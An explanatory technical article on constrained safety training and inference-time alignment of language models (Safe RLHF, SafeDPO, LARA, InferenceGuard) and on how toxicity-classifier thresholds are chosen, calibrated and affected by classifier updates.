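Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model based on Meta's first LLaMA, in three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Crowdworkers labeled fresh responses for each round, and from the second round on, the researchers also wrote prompts designed to make the latest model misbehave. On a test set that covered the harm categories and included some of these prompts, the share of responses that people labeled harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. Human judges also found Beaver-v3 more helpful.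 Its Elo score, a rating computed from pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

The threshold, the separate labels and two rounds of new prompts aimed at the model's weaknesses all contributed to the fall from 53% to 2%. A comparison with fixed penalty weights better isolates the threshold's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on R − ν · C with seven values of the weight ν from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the resulting models worse than the Safe RLHF model. In principle, a fixed weight can have the same effect as a limit on an average, as the earlier examples of random mixtures showed. Safe RLHF's advantage may therefore come from changing the weight during training, or the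 best fixed weight may lie between the values they tried.

### Pressure on a model that already meets the limit

In Safe RLHF, λ can settle at a positive value while the average cost is at the limit. Training then still rewards every reduction in cost, even in responses that were already harmless. Other methods change what the penalty depends on.

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, fine-tune a language model on a task while requiring it to meet limits that suit the application. They enforce the limits with logarithmic barriers, which add a term of the form

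−μ · log(d − average cost)

to the loss. The term grows without bound as the average cost approaches the limit from below, and its slope acts as an automatic penalty weight equal to μ/(d − average cost). With μ = 0.01, the weight is 1 when the average is 0.01 below the limit and 0.02 when it is 0.5 below. As training reduces μ, the pressure on a model that is comfortably within the limit fades away. The logarithm does not exist for a model that violates the limit, so a method of this kind needs either a starting model that already complies or a different formula outside the allowed region.

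Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the penalty altogether when the average is below the limit. They object to the adjustable multiplier because it makes training unstable and because its guarantee applies only to an average over many training steps. Their method maximizes

average reward − λ · max(0, average cost − d)

with a fixed λ. This is the kind of penalty on the excess that can match a hard limit at a finite weight. They prove that the best model under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The reason is that breaking the limit by more than ε would cost more than R_max, while the reward it could gain is limited. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a tolerance of 0.01 requires a weight of 1,000. (If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the possible gain doubles and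 this argument needs twice the weight.)

In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by experiment, and their program does not use R_max. The theorem also concerns the best possible model, which training may not find. "Certifiable" therefore describes the idealized problem, and the trained model's safety still has to be measured.

Peng and colleagues' Rectified Policy Optimization instead averages the excess of each response:

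E[max(0, C(x, y))] ≤ 0

An excess is never negative, so the average excess can be zero only if the model exceeds the limit with probability zero. Requiring a zero average therefore applies the limit to every response. The table applies the three penalties to Models A and B from the earlier example, with toxicity scores as costs and a limit of 0.1. Model A's outputs all score 0.09, while 92% of Model B's score 0.001 and 8% score 0.95.

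| Method | Quantity that λ multiplies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average minus limit | −0.010 | −0.023 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Average minus limit, or zero if that is negative | 0 | 0 |
| Rectified Policy Optimization | Average of each output's excess | 0 | 0.068 |

Once λ is fixed, only Rectified Policy Optimization trains Model B to improve its eight bad outputs in a hundred. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average. They chose this because they expect that a limit on every response would make training focus on the worst violations and become brittle. But safety compensation does less damage in their method than in Safe RLHF, because their costs are classifier scores between 0 and 1.

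With the simple update rule, the multiplier λ in Rectified Policy Optimization would also never decrease, because the average excess can't fall below zero. It would keep rising as long as any response broke the limit. This matters less than in MuCoLa, where a large multiplier distorts text that already passes, because in Rectified Policy Optimization the penalty on a passing response is zero whatever λ is.

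RAD puts a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe this earlier method of theirs as a response to the fact that an average can hide rare but severe failures. RAD requires stochastic dominance, which in its standard form means that

Pr[C_new > t] ≤ Pr[C_comparison > t] for every number t

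The new model's costs must exceed each possible threshold no more often than costs in the comparison distribution do. Model A's costs exceed 0.1 less often than Model B's but exceed 0.05 more often, so neither model dominates the other. To enforce the requirement, Chittepu and colleagues use optimal transport, which measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

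Stochastic dominance, like a per-output threshold but unlike a limit on the average, does not depend on whether the developer measures harm as a cost or as a probability. But dominance is a relative standard, so if the comparison distribution comes from an existing model that is often harmful, the new model can satisfy the constraint and still be harmful fairly often. HC-RLHF, an earlier method from the same group, keeps a stated limit and requires statistical confidence that the model meets it.

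### Do cost models react to keywords?

All these penalties depend on the cost model, and Pandit and colleagues make two serious criticisms of the one in Safe RLHF. They argue first that it reacts to alarming words instead of to what a response means. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock, and the response says that this takes a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. People labeled the response safe. The Safe RLHF cost model scored it at 0.80, which counts as unsafe because it is above zero, while Pandit and colleagues' model scored it at 0.05.

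The two cost models and human experts also assessed a Safe RLHF model's responses to 1,000 prompts. The Safe RLHF cost model classified 94 responses as safe, and the experts agreed on 86 of them. The new cost model classified 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The experts therefore agreed with about 91% of each model's safe classifications, but the older model rejected at least 628 responses that they considered safe. Training a language model against such a cost model would push it away from hundreds of harmless answers.

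XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. On the Safe RLHF model's responses to these prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07 and the new cost model scored 0.91. This is good evidence that the older cost model rejects too much, but weaker evidence that keywords are the cause, because a cost model with its zero in the wrong place would also reject most safe responses. The older cost model did about as badly on the harmful prompts, where the right response is a refusal, as on the harmless ones. Keywords could still explain both failures, because a refusal often repeats the alarming words.

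These results are hard to reconcile with those of Dai and colleagues, whose cost models classified between 85% and 96% of test responses correctly. The difference may come from the test data or the definition of unsafe. Pandit and colleagues wrote their own labeling rule, which treats any information that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. They fine-tuned their cost model on 2,500 labeled responses, including safe ones that contain sensitive terms, so its training covered this problem.

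Their other objection is that ranking responses by harmlessness can push a safe response's score above zero merely because it is slightly more harmful than other safe ones. They argue that the k(k − 1)/2 comparisons among k responses to a prompt outweigh the k safety labels. Five responses, for example, have ten comparisons and five labels. But in Dai and colleagues' published formula, each comparison comes with the labels of both responses, so ten comparisons bring twenty label terms. If the model could set every score freely, these terms would be strong enough to keep even the most harmful of the safe responses at or below zero. A neural network can't do this and may still make the mistake, but the number of comparisons does not explain it.

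Pandit and colleagues then trained a language model with their cost model and fixed penalty. People compared its responses with those of Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Counting a tie as half a win, the new model won 59% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. On 120 other jailbreak prompts, the new cost model rated 106 of the new model's responses safe, against 22 of Safe RLHF's. The human comparison is better evidence because the same cost model guided the new model's training. Both the cost model and the penalty differ from Safe RLHF's, so neither result shows whether replacing the multiplier helped.

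### Training with fewer models

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model, which takes a lot of memory. Two alternatives use less memory by building on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

DPO relies on a formula from RLHF. If training maximizes the reward and charges β for each unit of KL divergence from the original model P_ref, the best model gives each response a probability proportional to P_ref(y|x) · e^(R/β). Solving for the reward gives

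R(x, y) = β · log( P(y|x) / P_ref(y|x) ) + a number that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. A program can therefore adjust the language model until the rewards implied by the model's probabilities predict people's choices.

SafeDPO, from Kim, Jang and colleagues' 2025 paper of that name, applies this to a limit on every response. Under such a limit, the best model gives unsafe responses a probability of zero and safe ones a probability proportional to P_ref(y|x) · e^(R/β). Safe responses therefore rank above unsafe ones regardless of helpfulness, and two safe responses are ranked by helpfulness. Training requires only labels for whether each response is safe, so these can replace the cost model. As Du and colleagues describe it, SafeDPO swaps the winner and the loser whenever people preferred an unsafe response to a safe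 one, then runs DPO on the reordered pairs.

SafeDPO trains only one model, but that model does not fully satisfy the hard limit, since a language model gives every possible response some probability, including unsafe ones. The method also ignores how unsafe a response is, because slightly unsafe and extremely unsafe responses have the same label.

Du and colleagues return to a limit on the average and train two models. First they run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, which produces a model P_help. They then train a second model P on the harmlessness comparisons. If P is the best model for the combined reward R − λC, the formula above gives

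C(x, y) = (β/λ) · log( P_help(y|x) / P(y|x) ) + a number that depends only on the prompt

A response thus has a high implied cost if the second model makes it much less probable than the purely helpful model does. Training adjusts P until these implied costs predict which responses people ranked as more harmful. A larger λ makes the second model diverge further from the helpful one for the same difference in cost. If two responses differ in cost by 1, P changes their relative probability by a factor of e^(λ/β), which is about 22,000 when λ is 1 and β is 0.1.

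After training P, the full method samples responses from it and asks several people whether each one is safe. It converts the share who say "unsafe" into a cost with the inverse of the sigmoid function, updates λ with the simple rule and trains P again. Du and colleagues prove that, apart from errors due to limited data, the loss of reward and the violation of the limit both shrink in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds, so halving them takes four times as many rounds. The proof applies to a model picked at random from the K versions. The errors due to limited data depend on the number of possible prompts and responses, which is enormous for ordinary text, so a developer cannot use the theorem to work out how far a particular model may exceed the limit.

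The experiments also differ from the method in the theorem. Asking people again after every round is expensive, so the main version fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 and never checks whether the average cost meets the limit. A second version starts from the model with λ = 2 and adjusts λ using a ready-made cost model from Safe RLHF, which takes less than an hour of extra training. This version needs the third model again, but that model is already trained.

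Starting from Alpaca-7B, Du and colleagues compared their models with several others, scoring them with reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Both of their versions scored better than the others on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that grew out of Safe RLHF, they beat SafeDPO but not Beaver-v3. Beaver-v3 had the advantage of three rounds of fresh labels, and the scoring models came from the same project. The memory saving is more certain than the ranking. The version with a fixed λ fits on a single 96-gigabyte processor, and Du and colleagues report that training Beaver-v3 does not.

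### One multiplier for a model with fixed weights

Some developers can't retrain a model, or need to change its threshold too often for retraining to be practical. Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, published in July 2026, finds a suitable multiplier in advance and uses it to choose among the responses of an unchanged model. (One-shot and multi-shot dual alignment also compute the multiplier this way but then use it in training.)

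LARA starts from the same objective as Safe RLHF, including the charge β for moving away from the original model. For any given λ, the best model gives each response a probability proportional to

P_ref(y|x) · e^((R − λC)/β)

Finding the right λ then means minimizing a function of a single number:

g(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_y[ e^((R − λC)/β) ] ] + λd

where the responses y come from the original model. The slope of g is d minus the average cost of the reweighted model. If the slope is negative, the average cost is too high and λ has to rise. The average cost never increases as λ rises, so a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

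For example, suppose that a model gives two responses to a prompt equally often, one with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the other with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Set β = 1 and d = 0. At λ = 0, the reweighting favors the more helpful response, and the average cost is 0.46, above the limit. At λ = 1, the average cost is −0.46, which is stricter than necessary. At λ = 0.5, both responses have R − λC = 1.5, so the model again gives them equally often and the average cost is exactly 0. The program scores each sampled response once and can then test any number of multipliers by arithmetic, without generating new text.

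Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimated multiplier approaches the right one as the numbers of calibration prompts and responses per prompt increase. As with Du and colleagues' theorem, the constants are too large for practical use. Even if rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 1 and β = 1, one term of their error bound falls to 1 only with about 2.4 million responses per prompt. The more practical risk is that real users ask different questions from those in the calibration set. Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the calibration prompts many times and using one of the higher resulting multipliers, but they don't prove that this works.

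### Where LARA's theory stops

The developer can use R − λC to choose the highest-scoring of n complete responses, which is called best-of-n sampling, or to score each possible next token as the model writes. Chittepu and colleagues call the token-level version a "principled dual-calibrated heuristic" and do not claim that it enforces the limit on the average cost. The multiplier λ applies to a distribution over complete responses, and computing the correct next-token probabilities from that distribution would require summing over every possible continuation. Existing token-level methods already use an approximation instead, and LARA changes only the score they use.

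They describe the result for best-of-n as exact, but the theorem applies to the reweighted model above, and best-of-n produces a different distribution that depends on the number of draws. In the two-response example, suppose calibration gives λ = 0.45 instead of 0.5. The reweighted model's average cost would be only 0.05. Best-of-n with ten draws would nearly always return the more harmful response, whose value is now slightly higher, so its average cost would be close to 1. With many prompts and varied responses, such jumps partly average out. In tests on the BeaverTails dataset with two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, multipliers smaller than the calibrated one led to costs above the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The calibrated value also met the limit on Llama-3.1-8B.

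For Llama-3.2-3B, the calibrated multiplier was 0.6. With that multiplier, best-of-n was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF did best overall, and the token-level methods were less helpful than the original model. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses, best-of-n looked almost the same with a multiplier of 0, 0.6 or 2.

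Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to how GPT-4o-mini scores responses. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF models, so it seems to have rated general quality instead of two separate properties. This explanation may well be right, but the result is also consistent with changes in λ mostly affecting differences that only closely related reward and cost models detect. Human judgments of the same responses could settle the question, but the reported evaluation doesn't include any.

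### A safety budget for each response

A single multiplier treats every prompt alike. In February 2025, Ji and colleagues proposed InferenceGuard, which instead gives each response its own budget and keeps track of what remains. Leaving out a discount for later tokens, the rule is

remaining budget ← remaining budget − cost of the newest tokens

If a response starts with a budget of 10, successive pieces of text with costs of 2, 3 and 4 reduce the remaining budget to 8, 5 and then 1. Another piece with a cost of 2 would bring it to −1, so the program should choose a different continuation. Each response has its own budget, so a safe answer to one user can't offset a harmful answer to another.

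The program samples several possible continuations a few tokens long, keeps the best and extends those. For each unfinished text, a small network called a critic uses the language model's internal state and the remaining budget to predict whether the budget will last until the end and how helpful the finished response will be. Continuations predicted to run out of budget get a very poor score. If every continuation gets this score, the program stops the model from choosing the same tokens in the same positions, so that the next attempts differ.

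To prove that the ideal version of this method is almost surely safe, Ji and colleagues assign an infinite penalty to every response that runs out of budget. A policy with any positive probability of producing such a response would have an infinite average penalty, so a policy with a finite average has probability zero of producing one.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Costs are never negative, so a budget that has run out cannot recover.
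- The costs are bounded and satisfy technical continuity conditions.
- The model's internal state contains everything needed to determine the costs and the next state.
- Some policy achieves a finite average, so for practically every prompt there is a way to answer within the budget.
- The program finds the best policy.

A model that can always refuse will often satisfy the assumption of a finite average if the cost function gives refusals a low cost. Pandit and colleagues' findings suggest that this is not guaranteed. The assumption that costs are never negative is also doubtful in practice. Ji and colleagues use the cost model from Safe RLHF, which assigns negative costs to safe text. Unless the program removes the negative values, a response could exceed its budget partway through and be back within it by the end.

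The working version of InferenceGuard also replaces the infinite penalty with a large number, relies on a critic that can be wrong and tries only a limited number of continuations. The safety rates mentioned earlier are the shares of its responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts that stayed within a budget of 10, which were 91.04% with Alpaca-7B as the underlying model and 100% with Beaver-v3. The theorem applies equally to both models, so the nine-percentage-point gap comes from the approximations or from prompts where an assumption fails. Beaver-v3 had already been trained with Safe RLHF, so the search had far fewer harmful continuations to avoid.

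Ji and colleagues also ran best-of-n, beam search and other methods with a multiplier on the cost. Some of these had a reasonable average cost but exceeded the budget on individual prompts, and they were too cautious on prompts where the answers were already safe. This is expected when prompts that need different multipliers share one. The budget of 10 is a total over a response, so these safety figures can't be compared directly with those for Safe RLHF's threshold of 0 or LARA's limit on the average.

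## How the number is chosen

Researchers chose InferenceGuard's budget of 10, Safe RLHF's cost limit of 0 and MuCoLa's toxicity limit of 0.01. Each limit is a hyperparameter, and the reasons for its value have to come from outside the optimization. If a program chose the toxicity limit that allowed the most probable text, it would choose 1, because loosening the limit never rules out a text. If it chose the limit that gave the least toxic text, it would tighten the limit until almost nothing passed.

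### Rules in the original papers

For formality, Kumar and colleagues set MuCoCO's threshold at 0.5. They reason that most neural classifiers are poorly calibrated and simply predict the more probable label, so with two labels it is natural to require a probability above 0.5 for the wanted one. They suggest that if a classifier is well calibrated, a developer could set a higher threshold to get text with stronger signs of the wanted property. For toxicity, the wanted label is "non-toxic", so a higher threshold means limiting the toxicity score to below 0.5.

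By that reasoning, MuCoLa's limit of 0.01 needs a well-calibrated classifier. Kumar and colleagues report about 93% accuracy on a held-out development set, but accuracy only measures how often the score falls on the right side of 0.5. The classifier could have the same accuracy whether 1% or 5% of the texts it scores at 0.01 are toxic.

In MuCoLa's sentiment experiments, some versions of the method compare two language models, one for positive text and one for negative text, and require the positive one to give the output a higher probability. The threshold this implies depends on how common each kind of text is assumed to be. It is 0.5 if positive and negative texts are equally common, but if only one text in ten were positive, the same comparison would accept texts with barely more than a 10% chance of being positive.

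Similarity measures have no label that flips at 0.5, so MuCoCO's thresholds for them come from averages over a development set, a collection of examples reserved for choosing settings. When rewriting informal sentences, Kumar and colleagues required at most 0.15 on a measure that compares the meanings of whole sentences and at most 0.4 on one that compares their words. For translation, they used 0.2 on a measure of meaning that works across languages. They define the two measures of meaning as cosine similarities, which are higher for more similar sentences. An upper limit makes sense only for a distance, so the program probably used one minus the similarity.

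Setting a limit at the average is debatable, because about half of the development examples would fail it if their values were spread evenly around the average. If 0.15 is read as a distance, it requires a similarity of at least 0.85, but MuCoCO's rewrites averaged 0.79 with all the constraints active. The translation limit requires a similarity of at least 0.8, which is below the 0.85 that translations averaged without any constraint. A developer who wants to accept nearly everything that resembles the examples could instead set the limit at the distance that 95% of them stay below.

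A threshold can be fully justified when the constraint is a keyword. To make MuCoLa include a given word, Kumar and colleagues measure how far the output is from containing the word's embedding. They can calculate this distance for when the word is present, and in every embedding table they used, the distance was larger when the word was absent. They set the limit just above the calculated value, so any output that meets it contains the word. No such calculation exists for toxicity, because a classifier's design doesn't fix the score at which text becomes toxic.

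### The same limit on a logarithmic scale

Both methods apply their classifier thresholds to logarithms, so a setting can be hard to recognize. For example, MuCoCO's minimum formality probability of 0.5 appears as a maximum of 0.69 on the negative logarithm of that probability. The table converts three toxicity thresholds.

| Highest toxicity score allowed | Limit on −log(1 − p_toxic) | Limit on the classifier's raw output z |
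|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | −2.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −4.60 |

The thresholds in the three columns admit the same texts, but their spacing differs. Lowering the threshold on p_toxic from 0.5 to 0.1 changes the limit on the −log(1 − p_toxic) scale by 0.59, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the limit by only 0.095. On the z scale, the two steps are about equal. Someone who tries evenly spaced thresholds will therefore explore a different range on each scale.

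Confusing the probability and log scales does little harm when the threshold ε is strict, because −log(1 − ε) is close to ε when ε is small. The error grows as the threshold loosens, so a developer who enters 0.5 in a program that expects a limit on −log(1 − p_toxic) will get a probability threshold of 0.39.

### Two kinds of mistake

A better way to choose the threshold is to compare the harm of two mistakes. Suppose a program must either release or block a text. Let p be the calibrated probability that the text is toxic, C_miss the harm from releasing a toxic text, and C_false the loss from blocking a harmless one. Assume that correct decisions cause no harm or loss.

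Releasing the text has an expected cost of p · C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_false. Blocking is better when

(1 − p) · C_false < p · C_miss

Moving the terms with p to one side gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the threshold ε. Solving for the costs gives

C_miss / C_false = (1 − ε) / ε

so a threshold of 0.1 is the right choice for someone who considers a missed toxic text nine times as bad as a wrongly blocked harmless one. For 0.01 the ratio is 99, and for 0.5 the two mistakes are equally bad. With a ratio of nine, a text with a probability of 0.2 has an expected cost of 1.8 if released and 0.8 if blocked, so the program should block it. At 0.05 the costs are 0.45 and 0.95, and the program should release it.

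The ratio depends on what the program does. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes an add-on for news sites that by default rejects readers' comments that score above 0.8 on Perspective. If the scores were calibrated, this threshold would amount to a judgment that rejecting a harmless comment is four times as bad as publishing a toxic one. A language model can usually write another answer, so blocking a harmless draft may waste only a little computation, and a much lower threshold is reasonable. Blocking does more harm when the model has only one good answer, as with a request for an accurate quotation, and a single threshold for all prompts does not account for this.

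Toxic texts also differ in how much harm they do. If a missed insult is nine times as bad as a wrongful block and a missed death threat is 99 times as bad, the right thresholds are 0.1 for insults and 0.01 for threats. A classifier that labels both simply as "toxic" cannot apply a separate threshold to each.

Some systems can also send a text to a person for review, which gives them two thresholds instead of one. Suppose that a review always gives the right answer and has a loss of 0.2, compared with 9 for releasing an unsafe text and 1 for blocking a safe one. If p is the probability that the text is unsafe, review has a lower expected loss than release when 9p > 0.2, or p > 0.022, and a lower expected loss than blocking when 1 − p > 0.2, or p < 0.8. The program should then release texts below 0.022, block those above 0.8 and send the rest to a reviewer. A smaller loss from review moves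 the thresholds further apart.

Few organizations could state their cost ratio. Moderation API, a company that sells content filters, instead suggests thresholds based on its customers' past decisions. Its software compares the scores of items that moderators allowed with those they rejected, finds the range that needs review and shows the effect of new thresholds before the customer applies them. The company advises waiting until moderators have decided a few hundred cases. The suggested thresholds will reflect whatever ratio the moderators already apply, including any tendency to be too strict.

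The rule also applies to cost models if a cost is a calibrated classifier's raw output. A per-response limit of zero, as in Rectified Policy Optimization, implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, and a limit of −3 would imply that one is about 20 times as bad as the other. The rule doesn't apply to an average threshold d, which is the tolerated share of toxic texts. A service that writes 10,000 answers a day and can accept 50 toxic ones needs an average of at most 0.005, whatever threshold it uses for individual answers.

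### How balanced training data changes the meaning of 0.1

The cost rule requires true probabilities. A classifier trained on a set in which half the comments are toxic, as MuCoLa's was, gives scores that are too high when most comments are harmless.

Restoring the comments that Kumar and colleagues discarded multiplies the number of non-toxic ones by 8.75 (1.4 million divided by 160,000). If the classifier is calibrated on the balanced set, the odds at a score of 0.1 change from 1:9 to 1:78.75, which is a probability of about 1.3%. (The earlier estimate of about 1% assumed that 8% of the comments were toxic. These counts give 10.3%.)

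| Score from the balanced classifier | Probability in the original mix | Cost ratio that the threshold implies there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.3% | 8.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 79 |
| 0.01 | 0.12% | 866 |

A developer who wants to block comments with at least a 10% chance of being toxic should therefore set this classifier's threshold at about 0.49. For the original mix of toxic and harmless comments, a threshold of 0.5 suits someone who considers a missed toxic comment about nine times as bad as a wrongly blocked harmless one, so it is less lenient than it looks. The limit of 0.01 in MuCoLa's main experiment would suit someone who considers the missed comment 866 times as bad.

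The error can lead a developer who treats the scores as probabilities to block comments that should be released. A comment that scores 0.1 has a real probability of 1.3%. With a true cost ratio of nine, the expected cost is about 0.11 for releasing it and 0.99 for blocking it, nearly nine times as much.

### Recalibration

Correcting for class balance adds the same number to every raw output z. For MuCoLa's classifier, that number is log(160/1,400), or about −2.17. A score of 0.1 has a z of −2.20, which the correction lowers to −4.37, and the sigmoid function converts this to a score of 0.013. The order of the texts doesn't change, so a developer can correct either the scores or the threshold.

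This calculation assumes that toxic and harmless texts each look the same in the new mix as in the old one. If that held for GPT-2's continuations and about 3% of them were toxic, a score of 0.1 would mean a probability of about 0.3%. But GPT-2 doesn't write like a forum commenter. It might produce both fluent insults that resemble the classifier's training data and garbled sentences that resemble nothing in it. The classifier could be overconfident about one kind and underconfident about the other, and adding the same number to every output cannot correct both errors.

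The alternative is to collect new labels. A developer samples texts from the model in actual use, asks people to label them and fits a curve from the raw outputs to the labels. A common choice is

p_new(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·z + b)))

where the data determine a and b. The number b shifts all the scores, as a change of mix does, and a makes them more or less extreme, which corrects general overconfidence. Isotonic regression, which Jigsaw reportedly used for Perspective, can fit more irregular errors but needs more labels.

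Setting a low threshold takes many labels because few of the texts that score near it are toxic. If people label 1,000 texts that score close to 0.01 and find ten toxic, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, which corresponds to cost ratios from about 200 down to about 54. The labels therefore support a threshold near 0.01 but are too few to distinguish it from 0.006 or 0.015. Choosing a setting with a statistical guarantee takes further steps.

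Steering the model also changes the texts that the developer needs to calibrate on. MuCoLa searches for text with a low toxicity score, so the classifier may wrongly score more of its output as harmless than it would in an ordinary sample. A calibration curve fitted to GPT-2's ordinary output could be accurate for that output but too optimistic for MuCoLa's. If the developer changes the threshold, the output changes again.

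Recalibration also makes scores agree with raters' labels, which may not match the definition that users read. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. The instructions let raters label a comment toxic if it met either condition. A score that perfectly predicts those labels would be too high for the narrower public definition.

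They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. A threshold of 0.1 on Perspective therefore applied only to the first few sentences of a long answer. Splitting the answer into pieces and taking the highest score would cover the rest, but the highest of ten scores tends to be larger than the score of a typical piece, so a threshold chosen for single pieces would block long answers more often.

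Some mismatches are too large for any threshold to fix. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison of Perspective with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of Congress. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that the classifier flags, with a maximum of 1. Recalibration wouldn't help, because it changes the texts' scores but not their order.

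### Settings in commercial filters

Developers who use a commercial model often choose from a short list instead of entering a number. Google's *Safety settings* lists four levels for Gemini, Google's family of language models. Gemini's filters rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high in each of five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to get around the filters. For each category, the developer can turn the filter off or block only high ratings, medium and above, or low and above. Google always blocks some material, such as content that endangers children.

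The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers the models' own behavior safe enough for most uses. It advises developers to change the settings only if their application consistently needs it. The makers of a video game, for example, might accept more dialogue that the filter rates as dangerous. Google's page on the settings tells developers to test carefully but gives no rule for picking a level, such as a ratio for weighing wrongly blocked text against harmful text that gets through.

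These settings filter by the probability of harm, not its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up," although many people would consider the second more severe. A filter that uses probability alone can therefore block the milder sentence and release the worse one. Under the cost rule, the more severe harm should have a lower threshold.

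Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a version for business customers that also scores severity. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the filter converts it to one of the same four levels. By default, the filter applies both scores to requests made through the programming interface and blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level. The settings in Google's web console use only the probability score, so the same level can block different responses depending on whether the developer sets it in the console or through the programming interface.

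Google's rule, which blocks a response when either score is high, also differs from the cost rule, which multiplies probability by harm. A response with a very low probability of severe harm might have a low expected cost, but Google's rule would still block it. That rule is easier to explain than a product of two scores and more cautious about severe harm, but it can reject more harmless text.

The levels are also coarser than the thresholds used in research. In one of Google's sample outputs, a probability score of 0.229 for sexually explicit content is rated negligible. Even the strictest setting would not block that response based on probability, so a developer can't use the levels to impose a limit of 0.1 on this score. If the score were calibrated, the strictest setting would imply that missing a harmful response is at most 3.4 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A developer could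 apply the 0.1 limit with another option, which returns the scores without blocking anything, but Google doesn't offer it to all customers.

Developers should also set the level explicitly, because the page gives "off" as the default for recent models, but a later list still marks blocking at medium and above as the default.

Perspective left the choice of threshold to its users. Jigsaw published guidance, but Hartmann and colleagues write that researchers had validated the suggested values only for particular collections and tasks. Researchers chose a threshold for each study, often without reporting a reason. RealToxicityPrompts counts a text as toxic at a score of 0.5 or higher, while the news-site plugin rejects comments only above 0.8, so the plugin would accept a text scoring 0.6 that RealToxicityPrompts counts as toxic.

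Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access to Perspective in February 2026, according to the notice on its *Perspective API* page. It will close the service at the end of the year and will not help existing users move to another.

### When the scores change

A threshold is specific to one version of one classifier. Wikimedia's *new models coming to ores notes august 19th 2016* (2016) gives an early example from a service that estimated the probability that a Wikipedia edit was damaging. In the sample request, one edit scored 0.286 under the old model and 0.180 under the retrained one. The notes call this a slight change, but a tool with a threshold of 0.2 would have flagged the edit before the update and not after. Wikimedia returned a version number with every score, so users could at least see that the model had changed.

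Perspective had no such version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained it without publishing a list of changes, announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not announce them all. When other researchers rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the texts and the threshold of 0.5 were the same.

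The change also affected published comparisons between models. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the expected maximum toxicity of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, fell from 0.75 to 0.62 on toxic prompts when the researchers rescored its old outputs. A new method that scored 0.62 would have looked like an improvement on the published 0.75 even if it did nothing to reduce toxicity. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of tests for language models.

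Google limits this problem by not updating the adjustable filter for models it has already released, though it may change the filter for later ones. When a developer upgrades from one Gemini model to the next, the filter may therefore change along with the text it filters, even if the setting stays the same.

A developer can detect changes in a classifier's scores by keeping a fixed set of labeled texts and scoring it again after every update. If the scores have shifted, the developer can use the labels to find the threshold that best balances blocking safe texts against allowing unsafe ones. Without labels, the developer could choose the threshold that blocks the same share of texts as the old one.

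Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which former users can use to match their old threshold on a new classifier. Suppose 4% of a suitable sample scored above 0.8 on Perspective. A developer could score the same sample with the new classifier and set the threshold at the score that 4% of the texts exceed. The filter would stay about as strict on similar text, but it could block a different 4%, and the developer would need human labels to tell which choice was better.

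## What a stricter threshold costs

How much is lost when the system blocks a harmless text depends on what it can offer instead, and a stricter threshold leaves fewer alternatives. Texts J, K, L and M from the earlier example, which score 0.30, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.001, show the smallest loss that a stricter threshold can cause.

| Threshold | Texts that pass | Share of the model's output | Average draws needed | KL divergence from the model |
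|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | J, K, L, M | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | K, L, M | 50% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.06 | L, M | 20% | 5 | 1.61 |
| 0.01 | M | 5% | 20 | 3.00 |

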